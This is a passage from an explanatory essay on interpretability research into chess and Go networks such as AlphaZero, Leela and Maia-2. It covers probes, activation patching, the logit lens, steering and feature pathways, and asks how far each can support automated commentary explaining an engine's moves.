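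A low score can also have causes other than a missing concept. McGrath and colleagues suspect that the penalty on weights lowers the scores for pawn concepts in particular, because there are many pawns and the information is spread over many squares. The threat score depends on how Stockfish weights each threat on the board, and AlphaZero may weight them differently. Among the probe's worst errors in predicting Stockfish's total score, 12 were too favourable to White, and in all 12 White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's evaluation can ignore a half-finished exchange because its search will play it out, whereas AlphaZero's network apparently partly accounts for the capture. A comment in Stockfish's terms would miss this part of AlphaZero's evaluation.

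Most scores stopped improving around the middle of the network. McGrath and colleagues conclude that the later layers either select the move or compute features outside their list of concepts. They also broke down the activations into recurring patterns without using predefined concepts, and most of the patterns in later layers remained unexplained. This is a problem for commentary because the later layers are closest to the choice of move.

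*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) reports a sharper decline in probe accuracy in the 270-million-parameter network by Ruoss and colleagues. The study probed for six strategic concepts, such as knight outposts and control of the centre, using 1,500 expert-labelled positions. Accuracy reached about 85% in the early layers and typically fell to between 50% and 65% by layer 15 of 18. Lomasov and colleagues describe the later representations as "alien", but a linear probe would also fail if the network had used the concept and then discarded it, or stored it in a form that such a probe can't extract. McGrath and colleagues prefer these two explanations for the decline in their own study.

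Lomasov and colleagues also tested the probes on 240 positions from Chess960, a variant that shuffles the starting positions of the back-rank pieces. They report that accuracy dropped by 10% to 20%, but their detailed results show smaller drops, from about 1.5 to 12 percentage points. They infer that the network relies on memorised patterns. However, the probes were trained only on standard chess, so the probes may have memorised the patterns rather than the network.

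### Words from Go teachers

In *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations*, Tomlin, He and Klein (2022) probed for words that people use in commentary, rather than for terms defined by formulas, as Stockfish's are. They collected about 10,000 games of Go from a website where stronger players reviewed the games of weaker ones. The 9,524 games on full-sized boards contain 458,182 comments, with a median length of 14 words. For each position, a probe predicted from a network's activations whether the reviewer's comment contained a particular word. They tested the 30 most common Go terms in the comments, with 60 ordinary words as controls.

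They compared two policy networks. One had learned to imitate human moves from 228,000 games and played at the level of a strong amateur. The other, ELF OpenGo, is a much stronger program trained by reinforcement learning, like AlphaGo Zero. Each score below is the probability that a probe ranks a random position whose comment contains the word higher than one whose comment does not. Guessing would score 0.5.

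| Term | Rough meaning | Imitation network | ELF OpenGo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pincer | Attack on a stone approaching a corner | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Joseki | Standard local sequence | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Fuseki | Opening | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Ko | Repeated capture | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Wall | Row of adjacent stones | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| Atari | Threat to capture | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| Eye | Surrounded empty space | 0.67 | 0.73 |
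| Cut | Move that separates two groups | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Force | Demand an immediate reply | 0.58 | 0.58 |

Go terms were significantly easier to predict than the control words, and easier to predict from the trained imitation network than from an untrained copy. Largely the same words were easy to predict from both trained networks, whose scores had a correlation of 0.97. Words with everyday meanings, such as "force" and "up", were the hardest to predict.

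A probe could do quite well on some of the terms at the top of the table just by estimating how many stones are on the board, because "fuseki" means the opening, and joseki and pincers mostly occur there. The control word "opponents" scored 0.85 and 0.89, far above "atari", although it names no pattern. Tomlin and colleagues attribute this to the word's correlation with some Go concepts.

Tomlin and colleagues also wrote rules that detect cuts, eyes, ladders and walls directly on the board. Probes for these patterns averaged 0.96 and 0.98, compared with 0.68 and 0.70 for words in the comments. Much of this gap arises because reviewers often mention things that did not happen and leave out an atari that both players can see. The patterns were easiest to predict from early layers, and the words from later ones. They infer that the comments correspond to more abstract features of the networks.

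This result is encouraging for automated commentary because it connects a network's internal state with what a teacher would say about the board. But a probe for "ko" predicts when a reviewer will write "ko" about a game between two other people. It doesn't show that ko influenced the move the network would play there, and Tomlin and colleagues don't claim that it does.

### Concepts without a name

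Probes for human words can only find what people have already named. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025), the researchers looked for the rest. They took positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, disagreed about the best move, and compared the line that AlphaZero's search preferred with lines that it rated lower. For each concept they computed a direction v in the network's activations z that satisfies

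v · z(preferred line, step t) ≥ v · z(inferior line, step t)

at every step t, while keeping the weights in v as small as possible. If the preferred line scores 0.6, 0.8 and 1.1 along some direction and an inferior line scores 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2, the direction qualifies. It then stands for something that the preferred line has more of. For plans that prevent something, the inequality points the other way.

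Many such directions are useless or already familiar, so Schut and colleagues applied two filters. The first tests whether another network can learn the concept. The student was an early version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the relevant positions. The researchers trained it on example positions for the concept and checked whether it improved more on new examples than it did when trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates.

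The second filter tests novelty. Schut and colleagues recorded AlphaZero's activations for 17,184 positions from its own games and the same number from human games. From each set they computed a list of basic directions that can be combined to reproduce others. A concept passed if, for every number of directions used, those from AlphaZero's games reproduced it more accurately than those from human games. This removed 27.1% of the concepts that had passed the first filter. At these rates, 24 of 1,000 candidates would pass the first filter, and 17 or 18 would pass both. Because the novelty filter compares games rather than what people know, an idea that grandmasters understand but seldom get to play could pass it.

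Four leading grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn the surviving concepts. Each solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions and main lines, and then solved new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
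|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together the players went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24 out of 51. Results improved for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and got worse for two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small, because gains and losses distributed in this way imply a standard error of at least 0.3. The experiment also had no comparison group that studied unrelated AlphaZero puzzles, so the players may just have learned to expect strange moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think it is less likely for players of this calibre. They fairly describe the experiment as a proof of concept.

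A commentator can explain the moves in one of the puzzles, but it is much harder to say what that puzzle has in common with another for the same concept. In the first, the grandmaster developed White's bishop directly to e3, whereas AlphaZero plays it to g5 and retreats it to e3 after Black attacks it with a pawn move to h6. In one continuation, White later gives up the queen for a bishop and a knight, which works only because the pawn move weakened the position of Black's king. The second puzzle has a quiet queen move that prepares a pawn advance in front of White's own king. Schut and colleagues suggest that the concept uses tactical motifs to exploit weaknesses for strategic and preventive purposes, but this description would fit many good moves. They admit that the common element may not be clear.

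They also observe that describing any concept in words makes it resemble existing ones, and that a truly new concept may need a new term. A commentary system limited to existing terms would probably describe the bishop move as one that "provokes a weakness". This is correct and would satisfy most readers. But if AlphaZero's reason for the move is the broader pattern, the comment covers only the part that already has a name, and readers could not tell from the text that anything was missing. A system could instead label the pattern and show several positions in which it occurs. The grandmasters learned from examples in this way, without a label, but four puzzles and AlphaZero's analysis are a lot of material for a comment on one move.

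It is also uncertain whether the new directions represent AlphaZero's reasons for preferring a line. The method assumes that AlphaZero prefers a line because of a concept, but a direction can separate better lines from worse ones merely because it correlates with whatever makes them better. In an earlier version of the study, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), the researchers strengthened the directions for known strategic themes inside the network, and AlphaZero solved more puzzles on those themes. This is evidence that AlphaZero uses the known concepts, but it does not show that AlphaZero uses the newly discovered ones.

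### Present but idle

A probe can correctly detect a concept that doesn't affect the network's choice of move. Suppose White has a passed pawn on the a-file and gives checkmate on the other side of the board. A probe would detect the pawn in the network's activations, and a commentary program that relied on the probe might praise the pawn, although the network would have given checkmate without it.

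McGrath and colleagues fitted a simple formula that predicts the output of AlphaZero's value network from six of Stockfish's evaluation terms. The formula gave clear weight to material, king safety and mobility but almost none to imbalance, even though probes could extract imbalance from the early layers. The formula is only a correlation, but it gives no reason to cite imbalance when explaining AlphaZero's evaluations.

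The clearest example comes from Maia-2, a network that predicts the moves of human players and takes the player's rating as part of its input. Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Dumb*, collected over a million positions in which Maia-2 blunders at the lowest rating but finds the best move at higher ones. They probed the network for 172 concepts, many of them threats to particular pieces. The probes were about 96% accurate on average, and their accuracy hardly changed with the rating. Yet Maia-2 chose the best move in only 14.4% of the positions at ratings below 1200, compared with 89.4% at ratings between 1800 and 1999.

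The choice of positions guarantees a large gap in the moves, but not that the probes will do equally well at every rating. At the low setting, Maia-2 can therefore represent an attack on its queen and still leave the queen to be captured. A comment based on the probe that the queen is under attack would be true of both the board and the activations, but it would be wrong to give the attack as a reason for the move. When Jiao and colleagues retrained only the last layer, which turns the internal state into a move, the share of best moves at the lowest setting rose to 82.8%, so the earlier layers already contained enough information for a better move.

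Even when a probe can reconstruct the position of the pieces from a network, the network may not use that reconstruction to predict moves. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) trained 24 models to continue chess games written as lists of moves, with probes that reconstruct the board from the last layer. An opponent program then chose legal moves that made the probe's reconstruction as wrong as possible. A model that relied on this reconstruction should have made many illegal moves in response. One model trained on ten million random games eventually made an illegal move in 54% of games against this opponent, compared with 67% against an opponent that moved at random and 97% against one that directly tried to induce illegal moves. Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the reconstructed board plays no causal role in the predictions of most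 of their models. The models may still use information about the board in earlier layers or in another form.

This limits what commentary can claim from probes. The concept scores that Kim and colleagues gave GPT-4o justify a statement such as "Leela's activations indicate a strong passed pawn", but not "Leela played the move because of the passed pawn". Even the first statement may be wrong, because a probe may have learned something that usually accompanies the concept. A probe for danger to the king might respond mainly to the presence of the enemy queen. It would then score well on ordinary positions but mislead the commentator when the king is in danger and the enemy queen is off the board.

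## Experiments that intervene inside a chess network

Several studies go beyond the limits of probes by intervening in Leela's policy network and recording how its choice of move changes. They mostly examine the network without search, so their results concern the move to which the network gives the highest probability, which is not always the move the full engine would play.

### Squares where a piece will land later

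The Leela networks in these studies have 15 layers, and each layer updates a vector for each of the 64 squares. Components called attention heads pass information between squares, and each head has a weight for every pair of squares that sets how much passes from one to the other. The network scores a move from only the final vectors for the square the piece leaves and the square where it lands.

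This design led Jenner and colleagues to suspect that the network also stores later moves on the squares involved in them. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, they tested the idea with activation patching, which has four steps:

1. Run the network on a puzzle and record the probability of the correct move.
2. Run it on a corrupted board, which is a copy with a small change, such as an added piece, that makes the network much less likely to choose that move.
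3. Run it on the original board again, but replace one square's vector in one layer with the vector from the corrupted run.
4. Measure how far the log odds of the correct move fall.

The log odds of a probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)), which is 0 at 50% and negative below that. A large fall means the choice depended on information in the replaced vector. The researchers used only changes to the board that strongly affected Leela but hardly affected a smaller, weaker version, so that the changes would matter mainly to a player who understands the tactic.

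In one puzzle, White gives up a knight on g6 and then gives checkmate by moving the rook to h4. The corrupted board differs from the original only on h6, which lies between h4 and the black king on h8. In an early layer, replacing the vector for h6 had the largest effect, as expected. In the middle layers, h4 became important, although it is empty and the rook reaches it only two plies after the knight's move. In the late layers, the effect was concentrated on g6, where the knight lands.

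Jenner and colleagues found the same pattern across the whole set of puzzles. In layer 10, replacing the vector for the square of the third ply lowered the correct move's log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to turn a probability of 50% into 13%. The largest effect in each puzzle among squares with no special role averaged only 0.55.

They also found an attention head, the twelfth in layer 12, that often passes information from the square of the third ply to the square of the first. Setting the weight between those two squares to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles, a larger effect than setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero. Other heads follow the movement of a particular kind of piece, such as a rook. When the researchers stopped the heads for the piece that moves on the third ply from carrying information out of its landing square, the log odds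 fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles. Blocking the heads for other kinds of piece had little effect.

Information on h4 affected the probability of the knight move, so a comment that mentions the rook's later arrival there has some causal support. The experiment does not show that the network represents the idea of opening a rank.

The evidence comes from a narrow selection of positions. Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 puzzles and kept about 22,500 that Leela solved and the weaker network did not. In 83% of these, compared with 47% of the original puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually because it captures a sacrificed piece. The effects were weaker when the two squares differed. These experiments can't be used to support a comment on a quiet opening move.

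### How far the look-ahead reaches

In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) extended the experiments to longer puzzles with the same network. Replacing the vector for the square of the fifth ply lowered the correct move's log odds in most types of puzzle. The seventh ply seems to be near the limit of the network's look-ahead, since a probe could not predict its square well, though it did better than one trained on a random network.

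The results depended on which moves shared a destination square. If the opponent captures on the square the first move went to and the player then moves elsewhere, the head that Jenner and colleagues identified matters a great deal, especially when the line ends in checkmate. If all three moves go to different squares, no single head stands out. Cruz found the same dependence later in the line, which suggests that the network reuses some of the same mechanisms for different plies.

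Probes could extract the squares of the opponent's replies from the activations, but replacing the vectors for those squares had little direct effect unless one of the player's own moves went to the same square. Jenner and colleagues had suggested that the replies in such puzzles may be too obvious to matter, or that the first move remains good even if the network fails to represent the best reply. A comment that justifies a sacrifice by Black's forced recapture may therefore be correct about the chess without giving a cause that these experiments can confirm.

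Jenner and colleagues examined only one line per puzzle. To see whether the network also represents alternatives, Cruz selected 609 positions in which Leela gave each of two roughly equally good moves a probability of about one half. Disrupting the square of one line's first move made the other line's first move more likely. Disrupting the square of the same line's third ply often had this effect too, so possible later moves in one line affected the choice between the two.

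Cruz says the experiments cannot determine whether this is true planning or sophisticated pattern matching. A network could learn that a certain arrangement of rook, knight and king makes h4 important without working through the intervening moves. The comment about the rook's arrival on h4 would still hold, since the information matters either way. The experiments do not establish the stronger claim about the process, that "Leela calculated that the rook would give checkmate".

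### Winning moves that the output drops

In a study first posted in August 2025 and since revised, Sandmann and colleagues found thousands of positions where the network represents a winning continuation but does not play its first move. They used the logit lens, which sends an intermediate layer's activations to the output stage with only some rescaling by the later layers. The same method produced the layer-by-layer probabilities for the knight check on g6.

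The result is a hypothetical move, because the network never outputs anything at layer 8, and it is usually a weak one. In a tournament between the layers, the policy read from layer 10 was rated 1082, compared with 1670 for layer 13, the second-to-last, and 2268 for the full network. The policy read from an intermediate layer can therefore choose a brilliant sacrifice simply because it tends to choose captures.

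Sandmann and colleagues call a puzzle forgotten if the correct move ranks first at some intermediate layer but not in the final output. They collected 8,648 such puzzles that were difficult for the weaker network and in which the full network played the rest of the winning line correctly once given the first move. The solution involves a sacrifice in 87.3% of the puzzles. In 68.3% of cases, the network instead plays a quiet move, one that neither captures nor gives check.

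The first figure partly reflects how the puzzles were chosen, since puzzles that a weaker network fails to solve tend to contain sacrifices. In a general collection of 10,000 puzzles, 57% of the forgotten ones involved a sacrifice, compared with 26% of those the network solved. This comparison is better evidence that sacrifices are particularly likely to be dropped.

In 97.0% of the forgotten puzzles, the value network predicts a higher chance of winning after the correct move than after the move the policy network prefers. But these predictions are for positions in which the move has already been played. In the puzzle position itself, the value network gives an average winning chance of only 21.6%, compared with 63.0% in similar puzzles that the policy network solves, so a comment that Leela knew it was winning but played safe would summarize this poorly.

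To check whether the look-ahead had failed, Sandmann and colleagues repeated the earlier experiments on the forgotten puzzles. The square of the third ply was again unusually important, and a probe identified it with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles. They then took the forgotten puzzles in which patching had detected look-ahead and the correct move was still the favourite at layer 13, and cut the connection from the third ply's square to the first's. The correct move lost its lead in 29.9% of these puzzles, compared with 9.8% when they cut all the head's other connections instead. Look-ahead therefore supports the intermediate solution in a substantial number of cases. In the rest, look-ahead may reach the move by another path, or the move may be the favourite for a simpler reason.

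### Steering against safety

Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the late layers favour safe play. They took measures such as king safety and threats from the hand-written evaluation of Stockfish 8 and calculated, for each layer,

preference for a concept = sum over all legal moves of (probability of the move × change in the concept after the move)

Suppose a sacrifice lowers the player's king safety by 20 centipawns and a quiet move raises it by 10. If a layer gives the sacrifice a probability of 70% and the quiet move 30%, the weighted average change in king safety is −14 + 3 = −11. With the probabilities reversed, it is −6 + 7 = +1. On average, early and middle layers favoured threats against the opponent, while late layers gave more weight to the player's own king safety and to reducing the opponent's threats.

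This describes which moves the layers favour, but not what makes them do so. To look for a cause, Sandmann and colleagues used steering, which adds a chosen direction to the activations:

new activations = old activations + α · L · v

Here v is a direction of length 1, L is the average length of the activation vectors in that layer, and α is the strength. They obtained v by calculating which small change to the activations would most increase the final policy's preference for a concept, averaged over ordinary positions. A negative α pushes the activations in the opposite direction.

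The best result came from an intervention at layer 13, with α = −0.5, that made the network less sensitive to the opponent's threats. This recovered 71.7% of the 8,648 forgotten puzzles. In the general collection, the network then solved 519 additional puzzles but failed 129 it had solved before. Random directions tested the same way had much less effect.

Sandmann and colleagues conclude that learned preferences for safety override the solutions that look-ahead has found. I would be more cautious, because they chose the steering direction for its effect on the output, and it shifts the output away from moves that reduce the opponent's threats. When the alternatives are a winning sacrifice and a quiet defensive move, this steering should favour the sacrifice regardless of why the network rejected it. A strength of 0.5 is also a large change, half the length of a typical activation vector.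 With the same steering, the network solved 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved before, and in those puzzles there was no intermediate solution to restore.

### A rook sacrifice and a king move

In one published case study, White's rook on g3 stands between White's queen on f2 and Black's queen on h4. White wins by capturing on g7 with the rook, giving check. Black has to answer the check and captures the rook, and White's queen then takes Black's. The network's preferred move is instead the quiet king move to f1. Stockfish evaluates the position at more than six pawns in White's favour after the rook move, and at about two and a half in Black's favour after the king move.

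| Move | Layer 0 | Layer 6 | Layer 10 | Layer 12 | Layer 13 | Output | Predicted win after the move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rook takes g7 | 53.0% | 64.6% | 82.7% | 80.7% | 50.8% | 31.6% | 99.5% |
| King to f1 | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.3% | 6.2% | 30.4% | 53.0% | 0.9% |
| Queen takes a7 | 27.2% | 29.9% | 14.9% | 8.1% | 2.2% | 0.3% | 0.0% |

A commentary program that has to justify the network's choice might write that White calmly improves the safety of the king. This sounds reasonable but praises a losing move. A program with access to Stockfish would more likely write that the engine missed the rook sacrifice. That is correct about the move played, but it suggests that the network never found the sacrifice, which ranked first at most layers and still had nearly a third of the probability at the end.

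The experiments support a longer account. The network favoured the rook capture until its last layers, which shifted the probability to a king move, and in most positions of this kind, steering against defensive preferences reverses the shift. The comment about king safety may therefore be closer to the cause than the one about a missed sacrifice, even though it is worse chess advice. This account is still partly a guess for this position, because the steering result is an average over thousands of puzzles. The rook capture's early lead is also ambiguous. It had 53% at layer 0, where the other leading candidate was also a capture, so the network may at first have favoured it simply because it was a capture.

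### What search changes

Sandmann and colleagues also ran the forgotten puzzles through the search used in training, because the policy network learns to reproduce that search's visits. On average, 93.1% of the visits went to the correct move, and it received the most visits in 99.4% of the puzzles, so in nearly all of them the network's choice was a mistake by the standard of its own training. Such positions are presumably too rare in the network's training games to correct a preference that works well elsewhere.

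The rook sacrifice shows how search can override the network's move probabilities. If Q in Leela's search formula is the predicted chance of winning minus the chance of losing, Q starts at about +0.99 for the rook capture and −0.90 for the king move. With c = 2, ten visits in total and one visit to each of these moves, the probability-based bonuses are about 1.00 for the capture and 1.68 for the king move. Adding Q and the bonus gives 1.99 and 0.78, so the search returns to the rook capture despite its lower probability.

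Sandmann and colleagues report that the full engine solves the forgotten puzzles if it has enough time to search. It needs more search with the network's final probabilities than with those read from layer 13. On puzzles the network already solves, the final probabilities reduce the search needed. A faithful comment on the full engine's rook sacrifice would thus have to explain that the search chose the move because the value network rated the resulting position as won, even though the policy network favored a different move. A comment based on the policy network alone would give reasons for that other move.

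### Features and pathways

The logit lens shows when a preference changes, but it does not break down the computation behind the change. In April 2026, Lin and colleagues attempted this for BT4, a newer and larger Leela network, in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*. They trained a sparse replacement for each part of each layer, which imitates that part's output using only a few active components at a time. For the parts that process each square separately, the replacement computes

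z = the 30 largest entries of (W · x + b), with all others set to zero

output ≈ D · z + d

where x is the input for one square and W, b, D and d are numbers set in training. Each of the 16,384 entries of z is a feature. A similar replacement covers the attention heads and also shows which square each feature draws its information from.

People then have to work out what a feature means by looking at the positions that activate it most strongly. Lin and colleagues checked some of their interpretations against rules. A feature for the player's own pawns matched its rule perfectly. For a feature interpreted as capturing a pawn with check, 74% of the cases where it was active met the rule, but it was active in only 7.7% of all the cases that met the rule. Such a feature may respond to a narrower pattern than its name suggests. Other features have no clear interpretation.

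To build a pathway for a move, the researchers remove each active feature in turn and record how the move's probability changes. They keep the most influential features and connect those that affect one another. Because they make these changes in the original network, they measure real effects on its output. The list of features may still be incomplete, since the replacement layers reproduce the original ones imperfectly, in some cases accounting for only a little over 60% of the variation in the output.

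In their main example, White can checkmate at once by capturing the h7 pawn with the queen. BT4 gives this move a probability of 28.8%, compared with 35.8% for capturing a knight on g7 with a pawn and 26.1% for a queen capture on d7. The example is very unusual, as BT4 solves 99.6% of mate-in-one puzzles.

White's bishop on d3 protects the queen when it lands on h7. Three features in different layers carry information about the bishop's control from d3 to h7. Cutting this connection for all three lowered the probability of the mating move from 28.8% to 23.4%. Subtracting the features at double strength lowered it to 0.7%, but this adds the features' opposite as well as removing them, so the smaller effect is the better estimate of how much the move depends on them.

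The second finding is about Black's rook on f7, which cannot defend h7 because Black's knight on g7 blocks it. One feature marks the squares that an opposing rook covers along its rank, and it was active on g7 but not on h7. When the researchers copied its activation to h7, as if the rook defended the pawn, the probability of the mating move fell to 9.3%. Features for a queen attack on h7 also weakened or disappeared.

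The third finding is that White's pawn on g2, which plays no part in the checkmate, strongly affects the choice:

| Move | Original position | Without the g2 pawn | With the pawn feature on g2 removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queen takes h7, checkmate | 28.8% | 91.7% | 90.6% |
| Pawn takes g7 | 35.8% | 0.3% | 1.2% |
| Queen takes d7 | 26.1% | 0.6% | 0.3% |

Lin and colleagues suggest that the network overweights defence. The pawn protects White's queen on h3, and without it a feature related to queen exchanges becomes 37% weaker. A feature for threats against White's king also moves from g2 to g7. They describe these results as a causal chain, but the intermediate links are weak. Steering against the exchange feature raised the mating move's probability by only 3.6 percentage points, whereas removing the pawn feature raised it by about 62. Copying the threat to g7 lowered the pawn capture's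 probability by 3.2 points. The pawn clearly matters, but most of the reason is still unknown.

A typical comment on the network's choice would be that White wins a knight with check. This is correct, and any reader would accept it. Hardly anyone would mention the pawn on g2, but without it the network would almost certainly have chosen checkmate.

### Candidate moves side by side

Commentators often describe a choice as a sequence: White looks at the pawn capture, finds it insufficient, and then discovers the queen move. Lin and colleagues tested how far the network keeps the computations for different moves apart. For the two most probable moves in each position, they took the 100 most influential features and calculated

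overlap = features on both lists / features on at least one list

The average overlap was 7.05%, or about 13 shared features out of 100. The overlap fell to 1.63%, or about three features, when the network clearly preferred one move. It was highest, at 13.7%, when both moves started from the same square.

In positions where the network was confident, removing a feature changed later features on the same pathway by 67.1% on average, but features on the other move's pathway by only 1.8%. Lin and colleagues conclude that the network computes candidate moves in parallel. Cruz's results also suggest this. In positions with two promising lines, the attention head that links later moves to the first appeared to do so separately for each line.

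Some of this separation follows from the network's design. The network scores each move from the vectors of two squares, so the computations for moves on different squares would probably share few late features whatever it had learned. The measurements are therefore better evidence that the network processes the moves at the same time than that it analyses each one as a player would.

Commentary that describes the network trying one move after another is likely to be wrong, because each layer processes the whole board at once and every legal move has some probability at every layer. The logit lens can suggest such a sequence because the favourite move changes from layer to layer. A more accurate comment would be that the network gave three moves similar probabilities, with the pawn capture slightly ahead. A sequential account may be appropriate for the full engine, whose search visits moves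 one at a time, but it has to follow the record of the search.

### Checking a comment

The methods in these studies could be used to test comments written by a program, although the studies did not do so. If a program explained the checkmate by saying that the bishop protects the queen and the rook cannot defend h7, a researcher would first confirm both statements on the board, then find the features that carry this information and change them one at a time. Lin and colleagues have in effect done this, and both changes lowered the probability of the move, so both reasons have causal support.

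The test needs a comparison because a large enough change to almost any activation will affect the output. Sandmann and colleagues compared their steering with steering in random directions, and a checker could similarly use randomly chosen features of similar strength. A stated reason passes only if changing its feature has a clearly larger effect than changing the random ones.

A reason that fails such a test is harder to judge. When Sandmann and colleagues cut a second attention connection as well as the first, the share of puzzles in which the correct move lost its lead rose from 29.9% to 44.4%. The second connection had evidently compensated in part for the loss of the first. A checker who removes only one copy of the information may therefore wrongly conclude that the network did not use it.

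Researchers could not test many comments this way, because they have not identified features that correspond to them. There is no known feature for "White takes the initiative", and there may be none for a weak pawn. Researchers also have to find the features again for each network, so those for BT4 cannot simply be applied to BT5, the network that Queen reads.

LLAMIA reads a version of BT4, so researchers could remove a feature from BT4 and see whether the move probabilities and LLAMIA's comment change together. If the move changes but the comment doesn't, the comment has left out a cause of the move.
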